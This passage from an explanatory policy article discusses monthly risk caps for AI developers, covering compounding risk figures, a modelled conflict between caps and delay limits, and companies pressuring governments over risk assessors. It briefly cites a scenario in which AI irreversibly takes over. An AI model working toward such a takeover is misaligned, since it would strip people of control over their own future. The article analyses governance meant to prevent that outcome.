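Three companies that each ran a 1% risk every month would together reach about 40% in 17 months and 60% in 30 months. The group acknowledges that this risk is enormous but believes that racing ahead would be worse. In its example, AI has a 75% chance of irreversibly taking over if development continues at full speed. Even the 70% chance of extinction within three years that an OpenAI researcher reportedly gave averages only about 1.1% a month for each of three companies. Most experts' estimates are far lower, so a company assessed by typical experts would rarely reach the cap.

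A cap may also conflict with a promise to limit delays. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, used the group's figures to model a monthly cap combined with a maximum delay of 12 months. Without further safety research, the final AI system would be about 57 times too dangerous. Making it safe enough would take about 17 months if the developer devoted all its computing power to safety. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as the model assumes, no policy could meet both limits. Nobody has measured this productivity, so a government that made both promises could not know whether it could keep them.

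The choice of assessors could matter as much as the cap. If three assessors estimate a company's monthly risk at 0.1%, 0.5% and 5%, the simple average is about 1.9% and the company must slow down. If the company persuades the government to replace the third assessor with someone who agrees with the other two, the average falls to about 0.3%. The AI Futures Project expects companies to apply this kind of pressure.

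Partly for this reason, the group would start with simpler rules. One would require companies to use, for example, at least 70% of their computing power for customers and 25% for published safety research. Auditors could check those shares without estimating probabilities, although the government would need some view of the risk to decide that the requirement was worth imposing.
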